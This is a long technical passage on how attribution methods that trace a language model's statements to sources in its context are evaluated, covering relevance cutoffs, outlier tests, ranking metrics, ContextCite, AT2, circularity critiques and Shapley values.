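Small disturbances add up over the tokens of a statement. Suppose that removing an unimportant sentence lowers a statement's log-probability by 0.02 nats per token. Over five tokens the drop is 0.1 nats, a factor of 1.1 in probability, which is too small to call the sentence relevant. Over 40 tokens the drop is 0.8 nats, a factor of 2.2, so the sentence counts as relevant under the factor-of-two rule.

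This is more pronounced for whole responses. When Trinh and colleagues removed the source that Liu and colleagues' method ranked highest, the log-probability of Llama 3 8B's news summaries fell by about 52 nats on average. A source with a seventieth of that effect would still pass a cutoff of 0.69 nats.

Averaging over tokens, as in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, removes this problem. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) also averages, and treats a small effect as a sign that the model made the sentence up. Averaging works well if the source influenced the wording throughout, but it dilutes the effect of a source that supplies a single fact. With a cutoff of 0.1 nats per token, s1 would be relevant to the twelve-token statement, where its effect is 0.17, but not to a 40-token version, where it is 0.05, even though the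 year depends on s1 equally in both.

A tester can also measure only the token that carries the fact. If the year is one token, its probability might be 0.85 with s1 and 0.11 without it, a fall of 2.04 nats. The other eleven tokens together would account for the remaining 0.04 nats. The result barely depends on how many words surround the year, which makes this the best measure for short factual answers. However, somebody has to choose the token, which is easy for a date or a name, but a sentence that sums up an argument has no single token that carries its meaning. The tester also has to choose the token before seeing the effects, or they could pick whichever one gives the expected answer.

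### Looking for sources that stand out

A tester can look for effects that are unusually large for the context instead of fixing a threshold in advance. Liu and colleagues labeled sources this way to check whether their faster approximations found the same important sources as the exact measurement. They used the generalized extreme Studentized deviate test, which Bernard Rosner published in 1983 for finding an unknown number of outliers in a list of values.

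The procedure, as they describe it, goes as follows:

1. Take the largest effect, subtract the mean of all the effects and divide by their standard deviation. The result is called G.
2. Compute a critical value for a list of N effects, (N − 1)t / (√N × √(N − 2 + t²)). Here t comes from Student's t-distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom, at a significance level of 0.05 / 2N.
3. If G is above the critical value, mark the source as an outlier, remove its effect from the list and start again with the others.
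4. Stop at the first effect that fails, or after 50 outliers.

Their contexts have about 38 to 50 sources on average, so the limit of 50 rarely matters.

Suppose the five sources about the bridge are part of a context of 40, and the effects of the other 35 scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03 nats. In the first round, the mean is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so G for s1 is (2.08 − 0.08) / 0.36, or about 5.5. This exceeds the critical value of about 3.0, so s1 is an outlier. In the next two rounds, G is 4.8 for s2 and 5.5 for s3, so both are outliers too. After that, an effect would have to exceed about 0.12 nats to count as an outlier. Because this threshold depends on the spread of effects in the context, the test can detect effects well below the factor-of-two cutoff when most effects are close to zero, as they are here.

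With only the original five sources, the test flags no source, because G for s1 is 1.59 and the critical value for five effects is 1.72. A single large value among five raises the standard deviation so much that the value can hardly stand out. PNNL, a US national laboratory, recommends the test only for lists of at least 25 values, which excludes many systems that retrieve five or ten documents.

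The stopping rule causes a more serious problem. In NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, the tester carries out all the rounds up to the chosen limit instead of stopping at the first failure. The tester then finds the last round in which the value passed and counts every value up to that round as an outlier. This matters when several large values hide one another by raising the mean and the standard deviation. In the handbook's example, with 54 values, the first two rounds fail and the third passes, so the full test finds three outliers, while a tester who stopped at the first failure would find none.

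Contexts can easily produce this pattern. If four of 40 sources have equal effects and the others have effects near zero, G in the first round is 2.96, just below the critical value of 3.04. The procedure Liu and colleagues describe would stop there and label all four irrelevant, whereas the version in the handbook finds all four. If only three sources had such effects, the procedure Liu and colleagues describe would find all three.

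NIST also measures distance from the mean in both directions. In the context of 40 sources, this would make the guidebook an outlier too, because its effect of −0.18 nats is about four standard deviations below the mean once the other three outliers are removed. Liu and colleagues look only at the largest values, so they never mark a source that made the response less probable.

If no source matters and the effects follow a bell curve, the test should wrongly find an outlier in at most about one context in twenty. But effects seldom follow a bell curve that closely. Suppose the model can answer without the context, so that 39 effects scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.002 nats and one is 0.02. That effect has a G of about 5 and counts as an outlier, although removing the source makes the statement only 2% less probable. The test also fails when many sources matter, as they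 could for a summary that draws evenly on a whole article. If removing any one of 20 sources lowers the log-probability by 1 nat, and removing any one of the other 20 has no effect, G is about 1 and the test finds no outliers.

### An above-average share

Trinh and colleagues divide each positive effect by the sum of the positive effects, then check whether the source's share is at least 1/k, the average for a context with k sources. They built this rule to guess whether the knowledge in a passage reached the answer through the context or the model's training, but it would also work as a relevance rule.

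In the bridge example, the positive effects add up to 3.52 nats. The shares are 59% for s1, 24% for s2, 16% for s3 and 1% for s4. The average share is 20%, so s1 and s2 pass. If the context also contained 35 sentences with no effect, the average share would be 2.5%, and s3, the ferry sentence, would also count as relevant even though its effect had not changed.

This rule works worst on statements that have no relevant source. The largest of several positive numbers is never below their average, so at least one source passes even if every effect is a thousandth of a nat. No source passes only when no effect is positive, in which case Trinh and colleagues assign every passage to the model's training. The equivalent for relevance labels is to mark no source as relevant, but that result depends on whether a few tiny effects happen to fall just above or just below zero.

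### Discarding unclear cases

In *DocAttriBench*, De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) discard uncertain labels. Their dataset has about 296,000 questions and answers on 237,000 images of document pages. The sources are the parts of a page's layout, such as paragraphs, tables and pictures. They cover each part in turn, measure how much the answer's average log-probability per token falls, and label the part with the largest fall as the evidence.

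They then discard a question if the largest fall is below 0.1 nats per token, or if it exceeds the second largest by less than 0.1. They do this to remove questions whose answer appears in several places on the page, whose evidence is scattered over several parts, or which the page doesn't answer. If a dataset already marks the evidence, they only check that covering the marked part causes a large enough fall.

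The filters make the labels agree much better with human annotations. Three annotators marked the evidence for 100 questions from each of the original datasets (200 for one that has two parts). The labels came from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images. Depending on the dataset, 58% to 91% of them matched a human mark before filtering, and 88% to 97% did afterward.

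Part of this gain comes from leaving out the hard questions. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *One Fact, Many Places* that a benchmark built by covering parts of a page under-represents questions whose evidence appears more than once. In their sample from a benchmark of long documents, 19.5% of the questions had a required fact stated again outside the marked evidence. A method that does well on the questions that remain after filtering can find evidence that appears only once, but it may do much worse when evidence is repeated.

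The filters also average over tokens, so their results depend on the length of the answer. In the bridge example, s1 lowers the log-probability by 0.173 nats per token and s2 by 0.069. The gap of 0.104 is just above the threshold of 0.1, so the question stays in the dataset with s1 as its only evidence, and s2 counts as irrelevant. If the model had added one more token that no source affects, the gap would have been 0.096 and the filters would have removed the question. For an answer of seven tokens, a threshold of 0.1 nats per token is the same as the factor-of-two rule. For an answer of 18 tokens, about the average in the training part of the dataset, it requires a factor of six.

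The dataset excludes any question for which no source counts as relevant. This avoids a false label, but it also means the dataset can't test whether a method correctly returns no sources for such questions.

### Keeping the effects as they are

A tester can avoid the cutoff by comparing a method's scores directly with the measured effects. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* keeps three numbers for each sentence of an answer, without turning any of them into a yes-or-no label: the largest drop from removing one chunk of the context, the average drop, and the average of the two largest drops. It includes the two averages because a claim can depend on several passages.

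A cutoff between 0.68 and 0.70 nats separates those two nearly equal effects but treats 0.70 and 7 nats as the same. Using the continuous effects avoids both problems. But if no source matters to a statement, the order of the effects is just noise. A measure that looks only at ranks will then score a method by how well it matches that noise, and will give the statement as much weight as one that depends heavily on its context.

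Testing without a fixed cutoff can also show that choosing a better one would not help. AUROC takes all possible cutoffs into account. Abbas and colleagues used it to check how well leave-one-out effects distinguish claims that came from the context from claims that came from memory. They determined where each claim came from by replacing values in the passages. Across six models, AUROC ranged from 0.541 to 0.667, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the whole context did somewhat better, at 0.619 to 0.751. With values this low, no choice of δ would separate the two kinds of claim well, so a tester who wants to tell them apart needs another measurement.

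### When no source passes

A fixed cutoff in nats will leave some statements without any relevant source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider this informative, because a statement the model made from its training alone should not be traced to any part of the context. But a statement can also end up with none because several sources repeat the evidence, because an earlier sentence of the response already gives the fact, or because the statement is a stock phrase such as "Here is a short summary", which the model would write about any article.

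Running the model once more with the whole context removed helps to tell these cases apart. If the bridge statement stays near 0.80, the model didn't need the sources. If it falls to 0.01 although no single removal had much effect, the remaining sources were making up for whichever one was removed, and it would be a mistake to label them all irrelevant.

The test set should include statements that have no relevant source. A user who sees a source highlighted next to such a statement will take it as the origin, and it would be useful to know how often a method causes that error. The tester has to look at the size of the scores to find out, because some source always ranks first. The tester should also report these statements separately from the others.

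### Measuring the noise floor

The factor of two is not based on how much a model's output normally changes when a sentence is removed. Removing the kite festival sentence gave one measurement of that normal change, and a tester can collect many more.

Researchers can write or borrow sentences that have nothing to do with the question and are about as long as the real sources. They insert one of these at a random place in the context and measure the probability of the statement again. Removing the sentence would restore the original context, for which they already know the statement's probability, so each control takes one run. After many controls, they have a distribution of effects for irrelevant text and can place the cutoff near its upper end.

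The right percentile depends on the number of sources. If a tester uses the 95th percentile, one irrelevant source in 20 will be wrongly labeled relevant. In a context of 40 sources, that is about two false labels for every statement. To get only one false label in 20 statements, the tester would need roughly the 99.9th percentile, which takes a thousand or more controls to estimate. The tester can pool controls from many statements if the statements have similar lengths.

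Measuring the floor this way largely solves the problem of length. If removing any sentence lowers the log-probability of a statement by 0.02 nats per token, the controls for a 40-token statement will also show effects of about 0.8 nats, and an unimportant source with that effect will no longer stand out from them.

The controls also have to be on the same topic as the sources. Removing an unrelated sentence tests how the model reacts to a change in the text, but not how it reacts to losing something on the same topic. Removing the ferry sentence lowered the log-probability by 0.58 nats, and a sentence about fish in the same river would be a better control for it than one about a kite festival. If inserting and then removing the fish sentence also had an effect of about 0.5 nats, little of the 0.58-nat drop would be due to the ferry itself.

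De Grandis and colleagues report a measurement of this kind, although they did not use it to set their cutoff. For 1,600 questions that had passed their filters, they covered a random region of the page the same size as the labelled evidence. Covering the evidence lowered the log-probability of the answer about four times as much as covering the random region. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that had made the labels, the average falls were 0.914 nats per token for the evidence and 0.232 for the random region. With InternVL2.5-8B, which had no part in making the labels, they were 0.714 and 0.178.

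But both averages for random regions are above the cutoff of 0.1. On one set of questions about slides, the average for Qwen reached 0.458. For a ten-token answer, 0.232 nats per token is a factor of ten, so the factor-of-two rule would also accept many random regions. These figures probably overstate the floor, because a random region can overlap the evidence or cut through text that belongs with it, and a few large drops can raise an average. They also come from covering parts of images, so they don't measure the floor for deleting sentences from a text. Still, passing a cutoff of 0.1 nats per token does not by itself show that a part of the page had more effect than an arbitrary part of the same size would have. Requiring the top part to beat the second by a margin gives some further protection.

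An effect above the noise floor is real, but it can be too small to matter. With enough controls, a tester might find that any effect over 0.08 nats is more than noise, but a drop of 0.08 nats makes a statement only 8% less probable. The tester can reasonably require an effect to exceed the floor and also reach some minimum size, such as a factor of 1.5 or 2. The tester measures the floor but chooses the minimum size based on what the labels are for. Someone looking for hidden instructions from an attacker may want to see every source with a real effect, while a reader checking a claim may want only the one or two sources with the largest effects.

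### Reporting more than one cutoff

Because the choice of cutoff depends partly on the purpose of the test, a tester should show the results at several cutoffs, for example δ = 1.5, 2 and 4. For each cutoff, they can report the average number of relevant sources and the share of statements that have none. The bridge statement has three relevant sources at δ = 1.5, two at 2 and one at 4. If most statements in a test set vary this much, the labels depend heavily on the cutoff. The labels will be nearly the same at all three cutoffs if most sources have effects either far above 4 or close to 1. The tester can also compare the results to see whether the ranking of attribution methods depends on δ.

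No published study appears to do this for labels made by removing one source at a time. The closest is *OmniTrace* (2026), which traces the output of models that take images, audio and video as well as text. Its method uses a threshold to turn its own scores into labels, and the paper compares several values. For questions about images and text, a threshold of 1.5 agreed best with human-marked quotes on 200 questions set aside for this comparison. Audio and video had no usable human marks, so the paper compared thresholds by the effect of removing the labelled parts, on 54 video and 53 audio questions. In that comparison, no threshold was reliably better than 1.5, though lower ones did slightly better.

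The paper describes 1.5 as a safe choice, not the best one. The number applies to OmniTrace's scores, so it isn't evidence for or against setting δ to 1.5. The paper's results suggest that a moderate change in a threshold may matter little for some methods, but a test with about 50 questions for each medium could easily miss a real difference. The paper also uses the same threshold for MiniCPM-o 4.5 without checking it for that model.

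## Scoring an attribution method against the labels

Once the labels exist, a tester can run an attribution method on the same statements, rank the sources by score and check how close to the top the relevant ones are. Several measures summarize that ranking as a single number, and the same ranking can be excellent by one measure and mediocre by another.

### Measuring a ranked list

Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked sources that are relevant. Recall at k is the share of all relevant sources that appear among those k. A reader checking a claim needs high precision, while someone looking for hidden instructions needs high recall.

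Suppose a context has 100 sources, three of them relevant, and a method ranks those three 1st, 2nd and 20th. At k = 3, precision and recall are both 2/3. At k = 20, recall is 1 but precision is only 3/20.

Average precision does away with the choice of k. The tester goes down the list, notes the precision at each relevant source and averages the results:

average precision = (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/20) / 3 = 0.72

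AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant source ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. The example has 3 × 97 = 291 such pairs. The sources ranked 1st and 2nd are above all 97 irrelevant ones, and the source ranked 20th is above 80 of them:

AUROC = (97 + 97 + 80) / 291 = 0.94

Average precision (0.72) is lower than AUROC (0.94) because relevant sources are rare. The method placed 17 irrelevant sources above the third relevant one. Those 17 are a small share of the 97 irrelevant sources, so they lower AUROC only slightly, but a person reading down the list has to read all of them before finding the last piece of evidence. If the context had 900 more irrelevant sources, all ranked at the bottom, AUROC would rise to 0.99 and average precision would stay at 0.72. If the context had only 25 sources, with the same top 20, AUROC would be 0.74. An AUROC averaged over contexts of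 different lengths therefore depends partly on those lengths.

Average precision has its own drawback, because its chance level depends on how many sources are relevant. A random ordering has an expected average precision of about 0.07 when three of 100 sources are relevant, while its expected AUROC is 0.5 for any context. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for 200 HotpotQA questions, using human marks as the labels. Its method reached an AUROC of 0.855 and an average precision of 0.688, while a random ordering got 0.516 and 0.162. A tester who reports average precision should also report the figure for a random ordering.

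Some methods return a yes or no for each source instead of a score. Plain accuracy is a poor way to judge them, because a method that never names any source is right about 97 of the 100. Balanced accuracy averages the share of relevant sources that the method names and the share of irrelevant sources that it leaves out, so a method that names nothing gets 0.5. But when relevant sources are rare, balanced accuracy penalizes wrongly named sources only lightly. If the method in the example names its top two sources, it gets (2/3 + 1) / 2 = 0.83. If it names its top 20, it gets (1 + 80/97) / 2 = 0.91, although 17 of the 20 are wrong.

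Recall, average precision and AUROC all require dividing by zero when a statement has no relevant source, and software often drops such statements without a warning.

### How the cutoff can reverse a comparison

In the bridge example, suppose method A ranks the sources s1, s3, s2 and method B ranks them s2, s1, s3, with s4 and s5 last in both. Which method is better depends on the relevance threshold.

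| δ | Relevant sources | Average precision of A | Average precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | s1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | s1, s2 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | s1, s2, s3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each method swaps one pair of neighbours in the ranking by measured effect. Method A puts the ferry (s3) above the bridge's local name (s2), and method B puts the local name above the year (s1). Both methods have a rank correlation of 0.9 with the measured effects. Average precision falls only when the cutoff lies between the two swapped sources, so a cutoff of 4 lowers it for method B and a cutoff of 2 lowers it for method A.

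With thousands of statements, accidental swaps of this kind mostly cancel out, but systematic ones do not. If B regularly ranks sentences that link two names above sentences that state the fact, it will score worse at high cutoffs and better at lower ones on the whole test set.

### Scores that need no labels

Two other measures skip the labels and compare a method's scores directly with what happens when the tester removes sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced the top-k drop for contexts. The tester removes the k sources that the method ranks highest, all at once, and measures how far the statement's log-probability falls:

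top-k drop = log p(S | C, Q, E) − log p(S | C without the top k sources, Q, E)

For k = 1, method A's drop on the bridge statement is 2.08 nats, because it ranks s1 first, and method B's is 0.83. For k = 2, the tester needs new measurements with two sources removed together. Suppose the statement's probability is 0.08 without A's top two sources, s1 and s3, and 0.05 without B's, s1 and s2. Method A's drop is then 2.30 nats and method B's is 2.77, so B is ahead. For k = 3, both methods remove the same sources, so they tie.

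The order within the top k doesn't affect this measure, and a source that made the statement less probable can only reduce the drop. Nobody checks all 658,008 ways to choose five sources from a context of 40, so a tester can tell which of two methods has the larger top-5 drop, but not how far the better one is from the best possible choice. Because the drops are in nats, a few long statements that lose 100 nats each can outweigh hundreds of short answers in the average.

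The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, uses every source's score. The tester makes m random ablations, usually by tossing a coin for each source to decide whether it stays. Let vᵢ be 1 if source sᵢ stays and 0 if it goes, and let τᵢ be the method's score for it. The method's prediction for an ablation v is the sum of the scores of the sources that stay:

predicted(v) = τ₁v₁ + τ₂v₂ + … + τₙvₙ

LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these m predictions and the m measured probabilities of the statement. It is 1 if the predictions rank the ablations in the same order as the measured probabilities.

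Suppose a method's scores equal the five effects measured earlier: 2.08, 0.83, 0.58, 0.03 and −0.18. The tester makes three ablations, which keep s1 and s2; s1, s4 and s5; and s2, s3 and s5. Summing the scores of the kept sources gives predictions of 2.91, 1.93 and 1.23. If the measured probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.08, the predictions rank the ablations correctly and LDS is 1. Adding 1 to each of the five scores keeps the sources in the same order, so the top-k drop and average precision don't change. But the predictions become 4.91, 4.93 and 4.23, which reverses the order of the first two ablations and lowers LDS to 0.5.

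To do well on LDS, a method must therefore give scores near zero to sources that don't matter. Average attention is at a disadvantage because it gives every source a positive score.

LDS decides whether to remove each source by a coin toss, which removes about half the context. It therefore reflects how sources matter when many others are missing, while top-1 drop and single-removal labels reflect how a source matters when everything else is present.

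### ContextCite: a formula fitted to random removals

ContextCite works by imitating the model with a much simpler formula, called a surrogate, for one statement at a time. Its steps are as follows:

1. Make a number of random ablations, keeping each source with a probability of 1/2.
2. For each ablation, compute the probability of the original statement and convert it to log-odds.
3. Find a constant b and weights w₁ to wₙ so that b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ comes close to the measured log-odds.
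4. Use the weights as the attribution scores.

In step 3, LASSO minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. A weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the squared error by more than it increases the penalty. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter. If a context grew from 100 sources to 10,000 and the same three still mattered, the surrogate would need about twice as many runs as before, while leave-one-out would need 100 times as many.

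In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on responses that Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini generated for up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail. They scored the attributions for each response sentence separately, using LDS and the top-k drop for k = 1, 3 and 5, and compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and text similarity. With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four methods throughout, and it improved further with more ablations.

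Later tests mostly used newer models, and their results are less one-sided. In 2026, Trinh and colleagues ran four methods on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 32B, using the same three datasets. ContextCite had the highest LDS in all nine combinations of model and dataset, between 0.77 and 0.97. AttriBoT, the fast approximation to leave-one-out by Liu and colleagues, had the largest top-1 drop on both Qwen models, while ContextCite had the largest on Llama. On TyDi QA with Llama, the average drops were 64.2 for ContextCite and 38.9 for AttriBoT. No method can score higher than exact leave-one-out on this measure, so either AttriBoT's shortcuts made it much less accurate or the two methods were not tested on the same sources and statements.

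Pan and colleagues found a better way to choose which sources to keep in each run than tossing a coin for each one. Their method, CAMAB, keeps a running estimate of each source's weight and of how uncertain that estimate is. Before each run, it draws a plausible set of weights from these estimates and keeps only the sources whose drawn weights are positive. It then updates the estimates with the result of the run. With 40 runs on Llama-3.1-8B, its top-1 drop on HotpotQA was 0.521, compared with 0.429 for ContextCite and 0.024 for a randomly chosen source. On news summaries it did as well as SHAP, an older method that averages a source's effect over many combinations of the others.

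SHAP also beat ContextCite on every dataset in that comparison, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found that ContextCite beat a version of SHAP, most clearly when there were few runs. This may be partly because the methods were fitted to different quantities. Pan and colleagues fitted CAMAB and SHAP to the average log-probability of the tokens and ContextCite to its usual log-odds, then scored all three by the fall in log-probability.

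LASSO also complicates scoring ContextCite against relevance labels, because it gives many sources a score of exactly zero. Suppose that in the example with 100 sources, ContextCite ranks two relevant sources first and gives the third a zero, along with all 97 irrelevant ones. Its average precision could then range from 0.68 to 1.00, depending on how the software orders the ties. Averaging over all orders gives 0.70.

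### AT2: learned weights for attention heads

ContextCite has to start over for every response. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose AT2, a method that is meant to learn once how a model's attention relates to the effects of removal, and then apply this to any new text.

Most language models have many layers, each with many attention heads. Each head computes its own attention weights, and different heads serve different functions. In one football report, a head in the 19th layer of Phi-3.5-mini attended mostly to the lengths of three field goals that the model was about to list, while two other heads attended to unrelated words. Simpler methods average over all heads, which mixes useful heads with useless ones.

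AT2 gives each head h a coefficient θₕ. If aₕ(sᵢ) is the attention that head h pays to source sᵢ while the model writes the statement, the source's score is

score(sᵢ) = θ₁a₁(sᵢ) + θ₂a₂(sᵢ) + … , summed over all heads

The researchers made 32 random ablations of each of 2,000 training examples, then chose the coefficients that maximized the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the measured log-odds. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Attributing a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run. With ContextCite at 32 runs per response, AT2 takes less total time, including training, after about 2,000 responses.

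AT2 was tested on context attribution in 2025 with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each of four datasets of questions and news summaries. On top-5 drop and LDS, it did about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each example with many ablations. It clearly beat gradients and average attention, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. Cheng and colleagues later refitted AT2 for their own comparison. They checked their version on one model against the original training code, and both gave the same top-ranked source on every question.

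AT2 could give a high score to a source that made the statement less probable, because attention affects the probabilities of all the candidate words, not only the one the model writes. For example, when the model is about to give the year of the bridge, it may attend to the guidebook in s5 because 1934 is a candidate. AT2's score for one source also cannot account for how that source interacts with another.

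### The charge of circularity

All these tests grade methods by removing sources, and several of the methods remove sources themselves or learn from removals. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that this makes the grading worthless. They point out that a removal test is itself an attribution method, and that a test that deletes one word at a time is leave-one-out. A good result on that test then shows that a method resembles leave-one-out, not that it is faithful to the model.

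They demonstrated the problem on a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They compared leave-one-out, which deletes a word, with Marg, which averages over likely replacements for that word, and HEDGE, which fills in the rest of the sentence with a blank padding token. Then they varied how the test altered the reviews. Higher scores are better in all three columns.

| Method | Test deletes the top words | Test replaces the top words | Test pads the unimportant words |
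|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. The HEDGE column is weaker evidence than the other two because that test differs both in which words it alters and in how it alters them. It measures whether the important words are enough by themselves, and a method could reasonably do well on that but badly on deletion. The comparison between deleting and replacing words is cleaner, though the margin for Marg is small.

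Zhou and Shah (2022) proved part of the charge in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. If a test removes the feature a method ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes, no method can beat leave-one-out, because leave-one-out picks the feature whose removal changes the prediction most. The same is true of top-1 drop, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues themselves call leave-one-out an oracle for that metric.

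The same holds for relevance labels made by applying a cutoff δ to the leave-one-out effects. Sorting the sources by those effects puts every source above the cutoff ahead of every source below it, so average precision and AUROC are both 1.00 for any δ. The only exception is a labeling rule that also counts rises in probability as relevant, and even then, sorting by the absolute size of the effect brings both scores back to 1.00.

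ContextCite and AT2 have an advantage under LDS, though not a guaranteed perfect score. ContextCite fits its weights to the same kind of random ablations that LDS uses, and AT2's training maximises a correlation very close to LDS. Trinh and colleagues conclude from their results that measures of this kind tend to favour methods built on matching removals. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes a related complaint outside language models, reporting that comparisons are unfair when a method and a metric have incompatible goals.

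### Removal as the definition of influence

The usual reply is that defining influence by removal does not make the test circular. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that a source influences a statement if removing it would substantially change the statement's probability, and that they use ablations as ground truth both to train AT2 and to evaluate it. On this view, influence is the effect of removal, so the test does not miss some deeper fact about it. Exact removal takes a lot of compute, so other methods approximate it, and the test measures how good the approximation is, just as one might check a quick estimate of a sum against the exact total.

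This reply is sound for claims about approximation. AT2 could have failed on new texts, since its coefficients came from other examples. A surrogate can predict the ablations it was fitted to and still mispredict new ones, which is why Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise users of ContextCite to hold back a few ablations as a check. Average attention scores well on the same test with one model and badly with another, so a good score is not guaranteed.

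Exact leave-one-out always scores 1.00 against its own labels, whatever the model or context, because the score follows from the arithmetic. It belongs in a table of results as the ceiling, with a random ordering as the floor. The random ordering can also expose a flawed measure. Zhou and Shah found that it ranked best of seven on one published measure, which led them to a flaw in that measure, and *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that common tests for image models often fail to separate real attributions from random ones. The large gap between CAMAB and a random choice on top-1 drop suggests that tests that remove sentences from a text do not have this problem.

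The reply also does not support the claim that one method is better than another *in general*. Text similarity scores worse on top-k drop because it does not predict the effects of removal. It may still be better for finding a passage that supports the statement, which the test does not measure.

To support broader claims, a tester needs information that the attribution method could not have computed. Zhou and Shah stress that an attribution method can run the grading procedure on itself and search for the scores that do best, whereas a model that classifies reviews has no access to the correct answers used to grade it. They ran such a search, building a ranking of words step by step while keeping the 100 best partial rankings. On a measure that combines removing the top words and keeping only those words, the search scored 0.720, against 0.649 for the best existing method.

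They then retrained the model on altered data in which inserted or replaced words determined the label, so they knew which words it had to rely on. When they inserted single words into the reviews, the search found all of them. When they inserted whole sentences into reviews of both classes, it found 67% of the planted words, while simple gradients, the worst of the real methods on the removal measure, found 70%. A method's score on removal is related to how well it finds what the model depends on, but a good score doesn't guarantee that it will.

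Success at another task can serve the same purpose. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to cut HotpotQA contexts down to the highest-scoring passages, then had the model answer again. Over 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than using a surrogate fitted to 32 ablations did. The correct answers come from the dataset, so AT2 could not have been fitted to them. This is good evidence that AT2 is useful, but it doesn't establish that its attributions are faithful.

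Trinh and colleagues also use correct answers. They measure what share of the accuracy gained from the context remains when the model sees only the top k sources, and what share disappears when those sources are removed. Their score is the square root of the product of the two shares. TracLLM, which searches a long context for groups of influential sources, came first on this score in seven of nine settings, though it usually trailed on LDS and top-1 drop. They take the new ranking as a sign that probability-based measures miss something. But they computed the accuracy score on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and the other measures on general questions and news, so the change in ranking could come from the difference in data. The accuracy score also relies on removing sources, but it measures whether the answer is right rather than how probable a particular wording is.

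The reply does not refute Ju and colleagues' point that "removal" is not one operation. If influence is whatever removal measures, and deletion and replacement rank different methods first, then someone has to choose between them and justify the choice. Ju and colleagues think no such choice can be justified, and that researchers should stop using these tests to compare methods. That goes too far for contexts. Deleting a document, unlike deleting a word, leaves a context that the model could really have received, so deletion has a meaning apart from the test. In their ten-item checklist for attribution studies, Sarpong and Commey more modestly ask researchers to state the assumptions behind the scores they report.

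A deletion test can remove one source or several, and this choice can change which method scores best. In Zhou and Shah's experiment, leave-one-out was the best of seven methods when the test removed one word. Deleting the word it ranked highest changed the model's decision in 26.4% of reviews, compared with 25.5% for LIME, which fits a linear formula to random removals much as ContextCite does. When the test instead removed words one after another until none were left and averaged the fall in the model's confidence, LIME scored 0.682 and leave-one-out only 0.509.

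## When several sources carry or share the evidence

Leave-one-out measures what a source adds when every other source is present. If another source gives the same fact, the measured effect may be zero. If two sources are useful only together, each can get credit for the whole effect.

Two invented cases show how much this can distort the labels. In the first, two newspaper reports, A and B, each give the year a bridge opened, and the statement repeats that year. In the second, a user asks where the architect of a town hall was born. Source A names the architect, and source B gives the architect's birthplace. The table shows the probability of the statement in each case.

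| Sources in the context | Either source is enough | Both sources are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only A | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Only B | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the newspaper case, removing either report leaves the probability at 0.90, so each has an effect of ln(0.90 / 0.90) = 0. A tester would label both irrelevant at any threshold, although removing them together lowers the log probability by ln(0.90 / 0.05) = ln 18 = 2.89 nats.

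In the architect case, removing either source has an effect of 2.89 nats, and both sources get the right label. But the two effects sum to 5.78 nats, twice the effect of removing both sources together. The shortcut of removing whole paragraphs first fails here because it relies on the separate effects summing to the joint effect. It does worse in the newspaper case if the two reports are in different paragraphs, because removing either paragraph alone has no effect and the shortcut discards both.

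Removing one of two real copies seldom has an effect of exactly zero. Koopman (2026) points out in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* that retrieved documents may repeat the answer in the same or different words, and that the repetition may reinforce the answer or inflate the model's confidence. If the answer had a probability of 0.85 with one report and 0.90 with both, removing either report would have an effect of 0.06 nats, which is above zero but far below the factor-of-two cutoff.

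Some researchers want repeated sources to score zero. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose RISE, a score that measures how much information a source gives about the output beyond what the rest of the context gives. In their example, someone asks the way to a café. Two people say to turn left, a third says right, and the one asking turns left. They argue that an explanation should credit the first adviser and give the second almost nothing, because crediting both suggests that the turn needed two independent sources. An attacker could also make an instruction look more legitimate by repeating it.

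The score from Sengupta and colleagues does not do this. Given the second person's advice, the first person's adds nothing either, so the left turn is attributed to neither. They prove that exact duplicates both score zero. This conflicts with another of their results, that adding redundant text never changes the scores of the original sources, since adding a copy of a source reduces its score to zero.

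### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group earns among its members. To apply it to a context, let v(S) be the log-probability of the statement when the model sees only the sources in the set S. Start with no sources, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much v rises or falls as each one arrives. A source's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

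φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

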